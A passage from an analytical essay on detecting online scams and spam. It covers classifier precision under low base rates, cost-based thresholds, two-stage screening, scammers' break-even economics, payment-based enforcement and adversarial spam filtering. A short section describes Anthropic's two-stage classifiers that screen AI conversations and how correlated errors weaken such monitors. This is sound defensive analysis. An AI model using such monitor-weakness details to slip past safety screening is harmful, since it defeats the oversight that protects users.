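| Flagged by Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Flagged by Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Flagged by Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Flagged by Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| Offline | 17.7% | 41.3% |

The figures in the first column are low partly because some of the sites were very new. The second column is more worrying, because a week after Kaur and colleagues reported the sites to Google, Chrome still showed no warning on two-thirds of them. They can't say how much of the increase was due to their reports, since the services also detect sites independently and scammers sometimes take their own sites down.

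Detection depended heavily on the kind of scam. Between them, the four services had already flagged 61.2% of the sites that stole passwords, but only 17.4% of the others, such as fake shops and fake investment schemes. Hosting companies had taken down 34.8% of the password-stealing sites and 12.6% of the others.

There is less evidence on how long scam advertisements run. Google and Meta do not appear to publish how long the ones they miss stay up. The best evidence is still Meta's internal account of flagged advertisements that ran for days while awaiting human review.

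### What the three views predict about lag

The evidence doesn't fit well with recognition being the main problem. If it were, lags should be longest where cloaking is most common, and extra effort shouldn't shorten them much. Cloaking is the norm among phishing sites that steal passwords, according to Oest and colleagues, yet the protection services in the 2026 test caught these far more often than other scams. A small university team with two workstations also found thousands of scam sites that all four services had missed. Proper inspection could evidently detect those sites, although the test can't include any that also hid from ReDence.

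The median lifetime of hacked websites in drug searches halved within about three years, but the share of poisoned results doubled over much of the same period. This supports the hopeful view that enforcers can shorten the time before removal, but contradicts its prediction that abuse will then fall. Browser warnings are the best evidence for the hopeful view. They made phishing far less successful within hours, but most of the victims had already been deceived by then.

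If incentives determine how quickly abuse is removed, it should last longest where delay does the enforcer little harm. Cloud services that left spammers' directories open fit this prediction, as does the botnet whose operators faced little pressure. The difference between password theft and other scams may fit too, because banks and large brands have good reason to hunt for sites that impersonate them, and nobody has as strong a reason to hunt for a shop with an invented name. But that difference also has a technical explanation, since a fake login page can be recognized at a glance, whereas Kaur and colleagues needed a system that could read several pages of a website and check their claims.

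None of these studies compares lags before and after a regulator made delay expensive, which would be the decisive test. Taiwan's fines come closest, but the published results measure the number of scams, not how long they ran. Incentives explain the differences in lag somewhat better than the ability to recognize abuse does, but they don't explain why the financial company, which had a strong incentive to act quickly, detected the average attack only after most of the victims had arrived. For phishing, an enforcer has to act within the first few hours or protect the victims' accounts afterwards. It has more time for search spam, but it has to shut down the accounts and brokers that make pages easy to replace, because removing pages faster mainly led criminals to make more of them.

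## How the rarity of abuse limits what a classifier can do

An enforcer that has to act within a few hours can't have a person check every item its classifier flags, so most of the flags need to be right. That is hard even for a very accurate classifier when abuse is rare, because wrongly flagging a small share of the many innocent items can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million items a day and one in 100,000 breaks a rule. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 95 of the 100 violating items, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 10,095, or about 0.9%.

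The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which tells us how likely a cause is once we have seen its effect. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Violations that the classifier flags make up a share b × r of all items, and innocent items that it flags make up a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the violations' share of everything flagged:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

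To reach 95% precision at the same recall, the classifier could raise only five false alarms a day alongside its 95 correct ones. Its false positive rate would have to be one in two million, which is 2,000 times lower. Better recall would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 100 violations but still raised 10,000 false alarms would have a precision of 1%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of them would be real. Several of the detectors whose published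 results he reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than one in 100,000, although the best came close to it.

Axelsson also worried that people would stop trusting the alarms. He cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around one in 100, and that very few had rates as low as one in 1,000.

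### The same classifier in different populations

A classifier's precision depends partly on where an enforcer uses it. If the cloaking detector that Invernizzi and colleagues built kept its recall of 82% and false positive rate of 0.9% everywhere, its precision would vary as follows.

| Population | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled pages used to test it | 20.9% | 96% |
| Google advertisements on high-risk topics | 4.9% | 82% |
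| A population with one violation per 1,000 items | 0.1% | 8% |
| The 10 million items in the example above | 0.001% | 0.09% |

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect outside abuse detection, with a detector that treated every sudden move in the price of American stock futures as an economic announcement. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all of which had an announcement, it made no false detections. On the first Friday of each month, when the government usually publishes employment figures, its precision was 91%. But when it searched the middle of each month for inflation reports, which came out on only about a tenth of those days, its precision was 18%. That was close to the 17.7% the formula predicted and far below the average of the first two results, about 95%.

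The detector wrongly flagged 36% of ordinary days, which is a terrible false positive rate. The test on Federal Reserve dates could not reveal this because it included no ordinary days. Security researchers often make a similar mistake. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) notes that people install malicious software much less often than experiments on detecting it assume, and warns that precision can mislead when a test contains too many violations.

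The same formula shows that a classifier's flags are more reliable where abuse is common. In 2024, about 19% of Meta's revenue from China came from advertisements for scams and other banned content. If a similar share of the advertisements broke the rules, a detector with the error rates in the table would have been right about 96% of the time when it flagged one. Detectors for other kinds of abuse may be less accurate, and a share of revenue isn't a share of advertisements. Still, rarity is a poor explanation for leaving flagged advertisements up in a population like this one, though it is a much better one for caution across a whole platform or with abuses as rare as one in 100,000.

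### Where to set the threshold

Invernizzi and colleagues found no clearly best threshold for trading off missed abuse against false alarms in their own detector. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rules, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent item, and C_FN the cost of missing a violation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

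(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the threshold for acting from the relative harm of false bans and misses. If the two are equally bad, the enforcer should act when the probability of a violation is above 50%. Meta's rule of banning advertisers only at 95% certainty implies that a false ban is 19 times as bad as a miss, since 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95.

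The threshold can also be very low. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudster gains it $20, approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. So the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, even though a customer near that threshold is almost certainly honest.

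A bank bears its own fraud losses, whereas most of the loss from a scam advertisement falls on the victim. Suppose a false ban costs a platform $190 in revenue and a missed scam costs it $10 in handling complaints. The platform minimizes its own losses by banning an advertiser only when the probability of a scam is above 95%. Now suppose the false ban also costs the honest advertiser $310 in sales, and the missed scam takes $500 from victims. Counting everyone's losses, a false ban costs $500 and a missed scam costs $510, so the best threshold is just under 50%.

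The threshold formula leaves out the base rate because p, the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, already accounts for it. When fraud is rare, fewer advertisers reach a 95% probability, but that is no reason to set the threshold at 95% instead of 50%. A platform that defends a high threshold has to argue that false bans are harmful.

This only works if p is a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one, because engineers often train classifiers on samples with a far higher share of violations than occurs in practice. Elkan proves how to correct for the difference. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of violating and innocent items gives an item a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If there are really 99,999 innocent items for each violation, dividing the odds by 99,999 gives a true probability of about 0.02%. If 4.9% of items are violations, the same score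 corresponds to a probability of about 49%.

An enforcer that doesn't trust its classifier's probabilities can instead search past labelled cases for the cut-off whose errors would have done the least harm overall. Ling and Sheng explain that this only requires the classifier to rank items in roughly the right order.

### Screening in two stages

A classifier that is usually wrong when it flags something can still narrow the search for violations. In the example of 10 million items, only five of the items it does not flag are violations, and violations are more than 900 times as common among the flagged items as in the whole population. The enforcer can give the flagged items a more careful check that would be impractical to run on everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 method of finding objects in images, in which a first step that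 took little computation discarded most of the candidates.

If people do the careful check and each reviews 200 items a day, the 10,095 flagged items will require about 50 reviewers, who will each find roughly two violations a day. A large platform can afford this, but it is slow, and Axelsson expected people doing this kind of work to stop paying attention.

Another classifier can do the same job. Suppose the platform puts a classifier that needs less compute, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, in front of the original one. The first classifier passes on 99 violations and about 100,000 innocent items. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the original then catches 94 of the 99 violations and wrongly flags 100 innocent items. Precision rises from 0.9% to 48%, and the original classifier has to process only 1% of the items.

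The AI company Anthropic uses this design to screen conversations with its models for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a trial on a month of real traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The first stage can escalate so many because escalating an exchange doesn't refuse it. At 10 million exchanges a day, a 0.05% rate would still produce 5,000 flags a day. If only 100 of the 10 million were violations, at least 98% of the flags would be wrong, although a refused answer does an innocent user much less harm than a ban.

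The gain shrinks quickly if both classifiers tend to be wrong about the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two checkers with false positive rates f₁ and f₂ are wrong together:

f₁f₂ + ρ √(f₁(1 − f₁)) √(f₂(1 − f₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. The result can never exceed the error rate of the better checker. For example, if the rates are 10% and 5%, the two make the same mistake 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent and up to 5% when they are not. The formula gives these results for the two classifiers above.

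| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 48% |
| 0.01 | 410 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 3,200 | 2.8% |
| 0.31 (the highest possible) | 10,000 | 0.9% |

A correlation of 0.1 eliminates almost all of the improvement, even though it would count as near-independence in most settings. At the highest possible correlation, the cheap classifier still saves money but prevents no false alarms.

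Two classifiers' errors are probably somewhat correlated. The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model to label samples of what its users see, and its policy experts typically find that the model's false positives are borderline material (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). The same items would probably be hard for a second classifier to label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested pairs of AI judges in which a cheap judge referred its uncertain cases to a costlier one. Where the cheap judge was most confident, the costlier judge repeated 81% to 93% of its mistakes, so referring those cases too would have corrected few of them.

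Using a model from a different developer for the second stage helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These models made far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a production classifier, so the correlations don't carry over directly. A better approach is to give the second stage different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by combining a classifier that reads the conversation with one that reads the AI model's internal activity. The errors of these two classifiers were less correlated than those of two that both read the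 conversation.

Two-stage screening also lowers recall, because an item escapes if either classifier clears it. With the layered checks in the optimists' argument, by contrast, any one check can stop an advertisement. This catches more abuse but also raises more false alarms. Three independent checks with a false positive rate of 0.1% each would wrongly flag about 30,000 of the 10 million items. Combining the checks' scores can give an enforcer some of the higher recall and some of the reduction in false alarms, but only to the extent that the checks use different evidence.

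### Pooling evidence across an account

Abusive accounts often break the rules repeatedly, while a false alarm on an honest account may be a one-off. Suppose the 10 million items come from a million accounts with ten items each, and ten of the accounts commit all 100 violations. If the enforcer acts on a single flag, it will accuse about 10,000 innocent accounts a day, and an honest account will have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once over a year. If the enforcer waits for three flags on the same day, it will still catch practically all ten abusive accounts and will accuse an innocent one only about once every eight days.

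That calculation is too generous because it assumes that false alarms occur at random. A shop that sells kitchen knives may set off a weapons classifier with everything it lists, and three flags on its account are then hardly better evidence than one. Adversaries can also spread their abuse across more accounts. If each of the 100 violations came from a different account, the three-flag rule would catch none of them. Pooling works best when accounts are hard to open, or when the enforcer can tell that the same person controls several.

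Waiting for more evidence also lets the abuse continue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies this problem for computer networks, where acting on every signal wastes money and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

An enforcer should measure false alarms in the same unit it punishes or interrupts. If one flag is enough to stop a session, a false positive rate of 0.1% per message becomes almost 5% per 50-message session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets the thresholds of its AI monitors per session for this reason.

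### Milder penalties

An enforcer that isn't sure enough to ban an account can take a less drastic action. The threshold formula still applies if C_FN is set to the harm that action would prevent. If a scam does $100 of harm, for example, C_FN is the part of that $100 the action would prevent.

| Action | Harm prevented if the item is a scam | Cost if it is innocent | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
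| Permanent ban | $100 | $1,900 | 95% |
| Hold until a person has checked it | $80 | $20 | 20% |
| Warning shown to users | $10 | $0.05 | 0.5% |

The flagged items in the opening example have an average probability of 0.9%, so as a group they justify only the warning. The warning is still worth having, but it prevents only a tenth of the harm. Mild penalties may also fail to deter the most profitable scams, as with Meta's penalty bids. Users may soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on 100 innocent items for every scam, much as Axelsson feared with alarms. The warning would then prevent less harm than is assumed in the table.

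### What adaptation does to the figures

A classifier's recall can fall after it is measured, because an enforcer measures it on abuse it already knows about and adversaries then change their methods. If they bring recall in the example down from 95% to 50%, the enforcer catches 50 violations a day but still raises 10,000 false alarms, because honest people have no reason to change their behavior. Axelsson found a hint of this in a large test of intrusion detectors run for DARPA, an American military research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise, but he suspected that this was only because the testers had varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic.

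Adversaries who learn roughly where the threshold is can also settle just below it. Suppose 1,000 advertisers have scores between 90% and 95%, and 920 of them are fraudulent, consistent with those scores. The enforcer bans only accounts above 95%, so it bans none of them. Then 2,000 more fraudsters adjust their accounts to score in the same range. Now 2,920 of the 3,000 advertisers are fraudulent, or 97%. Under the enforcer's own rule, the whole group should be banned, but their scores are still between 90% and 95%. Elkan's correction doesn't help, since it applies only when violations become more or less common without changing in appearance. To discover the change, the enforcer would have to label a fresh sample of accounts from just below the threshold. Outsiders can't see the scores, so it is hard for them to know how often this happens.

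The base rate is hard to measure because whoever labels the sample also makes mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate the effect of these mistakes. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. At a true prevalence of one in 100,000, the same labeller would produce an estimate about 100 times too high. A standard correction subtracts the false positive rate from the measured prevalence and divides the result by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. In the first case, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%.

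The correction needs an accurate figure for the labeller's recall. Pinterest estimates recall by having people check some of the same items, but cloaking can deceive those people too. Suppose 0.2% of the advertisements users see are scams, and half of these show labellers a harmless page. The corrected estimate will be 0.1%. If scammers learn to hide three-quarters of their advertisements from labellers, the estimate will drop to 0.05%, and the platform will appear to have halved the problem even though users see as many scams as before.

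## What each side pays per round

A scammer who gets past the labellers still has to pay for every new account and page. If the enforcer shuts these down before they earn that money back, adapting adds to the scammer's losses.

### The adversary's break-even lifetime

Let C be what a scammer loses each time the enforcer ends an attempt: the price of the account and the page, plus a share of the cost of any evasion tools. Let q be the chance that an attempt passes the initial review, v the revenue it earns per hour while it is live, and a the hourly cost of advertising. If attempts that pass stay up for L hours, the average profit per attempt is

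q × (v − a) × L − C

Setting this to zero gives the break-even lifetime:

L* = C / (q × (v − a))

An enforcer makes the scam unprofitable if it removes attempts before L*, even though each one runs for a while. It can also lengthen L* by rejecting more attempts at review or by making accounts or advertising more expensive. If v is less than a, the scam loses money however long it runs.

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Horwitz found out some of these costs by placing test advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told three advertising agencies that he did not intend to follow Meta's rules, and each opened an account for him for $30 or less plus a cut of his spending. He planned to buy about $300 of advertising. The advertisements began to go live within 20 minutes of submission and reached more than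 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil in a week. They drew well over 100 clicks in the first four days, and more than three dozen people wrote to ask about the offer.

The $30 mainly bought protection from immediate removal, which Meta gives to the accounts of its large Chinese agencies. Unprotected accounts cost far less. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the text-message verification needed to open a fake Meta account sells for $0.08 on average.

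Horwitz's prices allow a rough example. Suppose every attempt passes review and a scammer pays $30 for the account, $1 for a web address and $2 as a share of a cheap cloaking package, so C is $33. The scammer spends $100 on advertising over four days, or $1.04 an hour, and receives 12 inquiries, or one every eight hours. A Reuters article republished by the Pulitzer Prizes describes a former Canadian army officer who lost about $28,000 to a cryptocurrency scam on Facebook. If one inquirer in 1,000 loses that much, each inquiry is worth $28 on average and v is $3.50 an hour. The break-even lifetime is then 33 / (3.50 − 1.04), or about 13 hours.

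| Change to the example | Break-even lifetime |
|---|---|
| None | 13 hours |
| Advertising costs 50% more, as with a penalty bid | 17 hours |
| Review rejects half of all attempts | 27 hours |
| The account costs $300 | 5 days |
| One inquirer in 100 pays | 1 hour |
| One inquirer in 4,000 pays | The scam never breaks even |

A price of $300 is plausible. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a shop selling Google advertising accounts with a good reputation for between £5 and €300.

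The result depends most on how many inquirers pay, and one in 1,000 is only a guess. The example also leaves out the cost of the people who talk victims into investing, so it understates what the scam costs to run. But an investment scam needs the advertisement only for the first contact. After the enforcer removes it, the scammers can keep taking money from people who have already written in. Still, a human review that takes several days would come too late to stop this scam from making a profit.

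### What the enforcer pays

The scammer pays per attempt, while the enforcer pays to inspect every item, including all the honest ones. Suppose a platform receives 10 million advertisements a day, of which one in 1,000 is a scam. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 9,500 scams and 9,990 honest advertisements. People check every flagged advertisement for $1 each, and wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms. Each wrongful ban costs the platform $190 in lost revenue and $10 to handle the appeal. The table takes its cost for automated inspection from PhishParrot, whose language model cost $0.002 per address.

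| Cost | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Automated inspection | 10,000,000 × $0.002 | $20,000 |
| Human review | 19,490 × $1 | $19,490 |
| Lost revenue from wrongful bans | 500 × $190 | $95,000 |
| Appeals | 500 × $10 | $5,000 |
| Total | | $139,490 |

If each attempt costs $33, the scammers spend $330,000 a day, more than twice as much as the platform. If each costs $1, they spend only $10,000.

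These totals are a poor guide to who would win a spending race, because most of the platform's costs don't depend on the scammers. If scammers double their attempts to 20,000, the platform pays another $20 for inspection and $9,500 for human review, or about $0.95 per extra attempt, while the number of wrongful bans stays the same. Per-attempt costs favour the scammer only when an attempt costs the scammer less than the resulting human work costs the platform. A scammer who pays $33 per attempt is far from that point, but one who pays $0.08 could overload the reviewers cheaply. If every banned scammer also appealed, each extra attempt would cost the platform about $10.50.

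An enforcer can save money by focusing on areas where abuse is common. A 2022 analysis in the Meta documents found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If the 70% still held, checking every new advertiser would cost about $29 for each bad one, roughly what Horwitz paid for an account. Account checks can also add friction for legitimate users, as Gurley and Allen note.

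### How little spam needs to sell

Revenue is the hardest figure to find for the adversary's side, because criminals don't publish accounts. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it for email spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet of infected home and office computers. They ran eight of the machines that relayed commands to the rest, and changed the links in some of the spam so that they led to a harmless copy of the spammers' website. Nobody could pay there, so the researchers counted each attempted purchase as a sale.

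In 26 days, the botnet sent 347.6 million emails advertising a pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy, or about one for every 12 million emails sent. Their orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

Sending the emails would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million. A spammer typically kept about half of each sale as commission, which works out at $4 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the campaign made sense only if Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and didn't pay the going rate. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put sales for the whole network at around $7,000 a day.

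Gmail already let fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts. But another million emails cost a botnet owner almost nothing, so the obvious response to a better filter is to send more. Removing the website quickly would also have had a limited effect, since most visitors came within a day of the email, though 10% took between a week and a month.

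Kanich and colleagues thought the profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to hurt. They also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a small sample.

### Three banks

Because sending more email was so cheap, researchers looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and traced the shops behind them. They then bought drugs, counterfeit watches and software from these shops, and for 76 purchases they learned which bank had received the money. The table also draws on *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers.

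| What the seller needs | Cost of replacing it | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Under $1 in bulk, and a few minutes | One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised addresses, but about 900 others were available |
| Hosting | From about $30 a month, or $5 to $200 for a thousand hacked computers | Thousands of companies |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Days or weeks, set-up fees and any money the old bank keeps | 13 in the test purchases, three of which served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods |

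The 95% figure is based on the assumption that all the shops in a sales network used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months and found only one new bank.

Losing a bank also costs the seller money it has already earned. Banks that take on risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. A seller whose account closes can lose all the money held back, which equals 9 to 18 days of revenue if sales are steady. C in the break-even formula then grows with the size of the business, unlike the cost of a web address.

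### Cutting off payment

McCoy and colleagues could test the idea because software and drug companies had begun to use it. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product, identify the bank that took the payment, and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. Over two years the researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales networks, 25 for drugs and 15 for software, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case the payment account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same sales network.

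| Next purchase | Account closed without a complaint (185) | Account closed after a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but the last row shows that they rarely put a seller out of business. The overall figure combines two trades with different results. For software, 6 of 16 cases with a complaint had no further successful purchases, compared with 8 of 44 without one. For drugs, the shares were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make failure more likely.

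McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software maker targeted every sales network and complained about each new account the networks opened, so banks had no reason to accept them. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A Latvian bank that served several of these networks collapsed at about the same time, which may account for some of the effect. The complaints about drugs were less thorough, and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

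In response, two software networks kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could object to counterfeits. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generics. Other pharmacies had their banks record drug sales as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. The share of drug payments with a false label rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study, although the card networks could impose large fines for mislabeling. Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success.

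Some pharmacies tried to identify the undercover buyers. Like enforcers, they had to inspect every customer to find a few investigators, and they lost honest buyers by mistake. When one network began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. A cloaker loses nothing by turning away a suspicious visitor, but these sellers were turning away people who had already decided to pay.

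Action against payment accounts also had some success against services that knock websites offline for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that it limited what these services could do and made accepting payments riskier.

### Counterfeit handbags and seized domains

Luxury brands have mostly targeted the inexpensive parts of counterfeiters' operations. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) tracked Google results for counterfeit goods in 16 categories, most of them single brands, for eight months. They found 2.8 million manipulated results, which led through 27,008 doorway pages to 7,484 shops. The results they could attribute came from just 52 campaigns.

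A counterfeit of a $2,400 handbag sold for $250 and typically cost as little as $20 to make. The profit from one handbag could pay for dozens of new web addresses, which cost a few dollars each. Brand owners could ask a court to seize a shop's address, but this cost 50 to 100 times as much as the seller paid for a new one and took days or weeks. The seller could buy another address in minutes and have it ranking well in Google within a day. To save on legal fees, the brands collected hundreds or thousands of addresses before going to court, which gave each shop even longer to trade.

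Google could demote the doorway pages or remove them from its results. It also attached a warning to hacked websites, but usually only to the home page, while the doorway was often elsewhere on the site. Some campaigns used a form of cloaking that showed the counterfeit shop only after a visitor's browser had fully loaded the page. This forced inspectors to run a complete browser for every page they checked, which took more computing for each page. Wang and colleagues concluded that the existing measures had limited impact.

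### When a scarce input stops being scarce

The evidence so far suggests that enforcement works best against things that are hard to replace. The Cambridge figures allow a further test because the price of the same fake account varies by country. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the index that produced them, which tracks over 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The paper attributes the difference to SIM card prices and to rules that require photo identification.

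Japan's high price doesn't necessarily protect people in Japan, because a scammer can open a Facebook account with a cheap Russian or British number and use it anywhere. This is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where an account is tied to a visible phone number. Accounts on both are also consistently expensive, at $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. Before national elections, prices in the countries concerned rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

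Making a cheap input somewhat more expensive achieves little. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. On an $0.08 account, that increase would add about three cents.

Attackers may also find scarce resources easier to obtain or do without. Bitcoin was little use to software counterfeiters in 2012 because few of their customers had any, but Reuters now counts untraceable cryptocurrency payments among the causes of the rise in social media fraud. A scammer who persuades a victim to pay in cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank that accepts cards, so complaints to Visa would have no effect. Verified identities may also be getting less scarce, since DomainTools found a shop selling TikTok accounts described as already verified under China's real-name rules.

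### Generative AI on both sides

Meta's software offered to improve Horwitz's advertisements and produced ten variants with new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities, and new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined the option to run them all and have the software shift his money to the most successful.

Cheaper wording hardly changes the break-even example, because nearly all of the $33 is spent on the account. Better wording could matter more, since 50% more inquiries would cut the break-even lifetime from 13 hours to eight. Language models could also handle some of the conversations with victims, which is labour the example left out. The Cambridge team notes that bots can now adapt their messages to seem more human.

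Scammers may benefit most from getting things that used to be scarce. If the AI-forged identity documents that Meta's consultants came across become reliable, a verified account will cost little more than an unverified one. Nobody seems to have published a price for such forgeries, or compared the cost of a scam campaign before and after these tools arrived.

Enforcers gain most clearly in accuracy. An 80% cut in wrongful bans, like the one Google reports, would save the hypothetical platform $76,000 a day in lost revenue, nearly four times its whole bill for automated inspection. AI could also make it less effective to swamp reviewers with cheap attempts. If a model could check flags as well as a person for one cent each, an extra attempt would cost the platform about a cent, well below the $0.08 price of the cheapest fake accounts. Appeals that still needed a person would remain expensive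 to review, while a scammer can have a language model write an appeal for almost nothing.

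## Whether retraining catches up with attackers who adapt

Cheaper checks help an enforcer only while its classifier still detects the abuse. Classifiers learn from past examples, so they tend to get worse as scammers change their methods. Enforcers compensate by retraining them on newer examples. This is fairly simple when the changes have nothing to do with the classifier, as when shoppers start looking for new products. It is harder when people change their behaviour because of the classifier, since they may respond to each new version as well.

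### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game between a spammer and a filter. The filter gives each word a weight based on how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows the weights, gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each harmless word added as a disguise, so adding more than 20 words to a message loses more points than getting it through gains.

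Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's reasoning. For each message that looks innocent, it calculates which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as that message and counts their combined probability as evidence of spam. They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list.

| Filter | Spammer's response | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
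|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds innocent words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Adds innocent words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Replaces words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of the spam to catching none. The adversary-aware filter recovered almost completely when the spammer added words and partly when the spammer substituted synonyms. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages. Because a spammer who disguises everything no longer sends plain spam, a legitimate message that resembles plain spam becomes less suspicious. But the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designers expected, and real spammers may not.

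When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a spam filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added the words that the filter treated as the strongest signs of legitimate email. The next filter was trained on spam containing those words and no longer treated them as legitimate, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words were gone from the spam, the filter trained on it treated them as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to using them. The adversary-aware filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round, so keeping older examples might have broken the cycle.

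### What a higher threshold costs honest users

These disguises worked because the filter relied on something attackers could easily change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own. The number predicts success at school until parents hear about the rule and buy books that nobody will read. In the paper's model, the defender publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether passing is worth the effort. The model sets the value of being accepted rather than rejected at 2.

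Suppose an advertising platform gives new advertisers a trust score, accepts anyone who scores at least 10, and rejects anyone below that. Before anyone adapts, all honest advertisers score at least 10 and all scammers score less. Raising a score by one unit costs 1, and passing is worth 2 to a scammer, so scammers who start above 8 will pay to reach 10. To keep them out, the platform has to raise the threshold by 2.

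| Advertiser | Starting score | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer | 7 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Scammer | 9 | Pays 1 and passes | Rejected, because passing would cost 3 |
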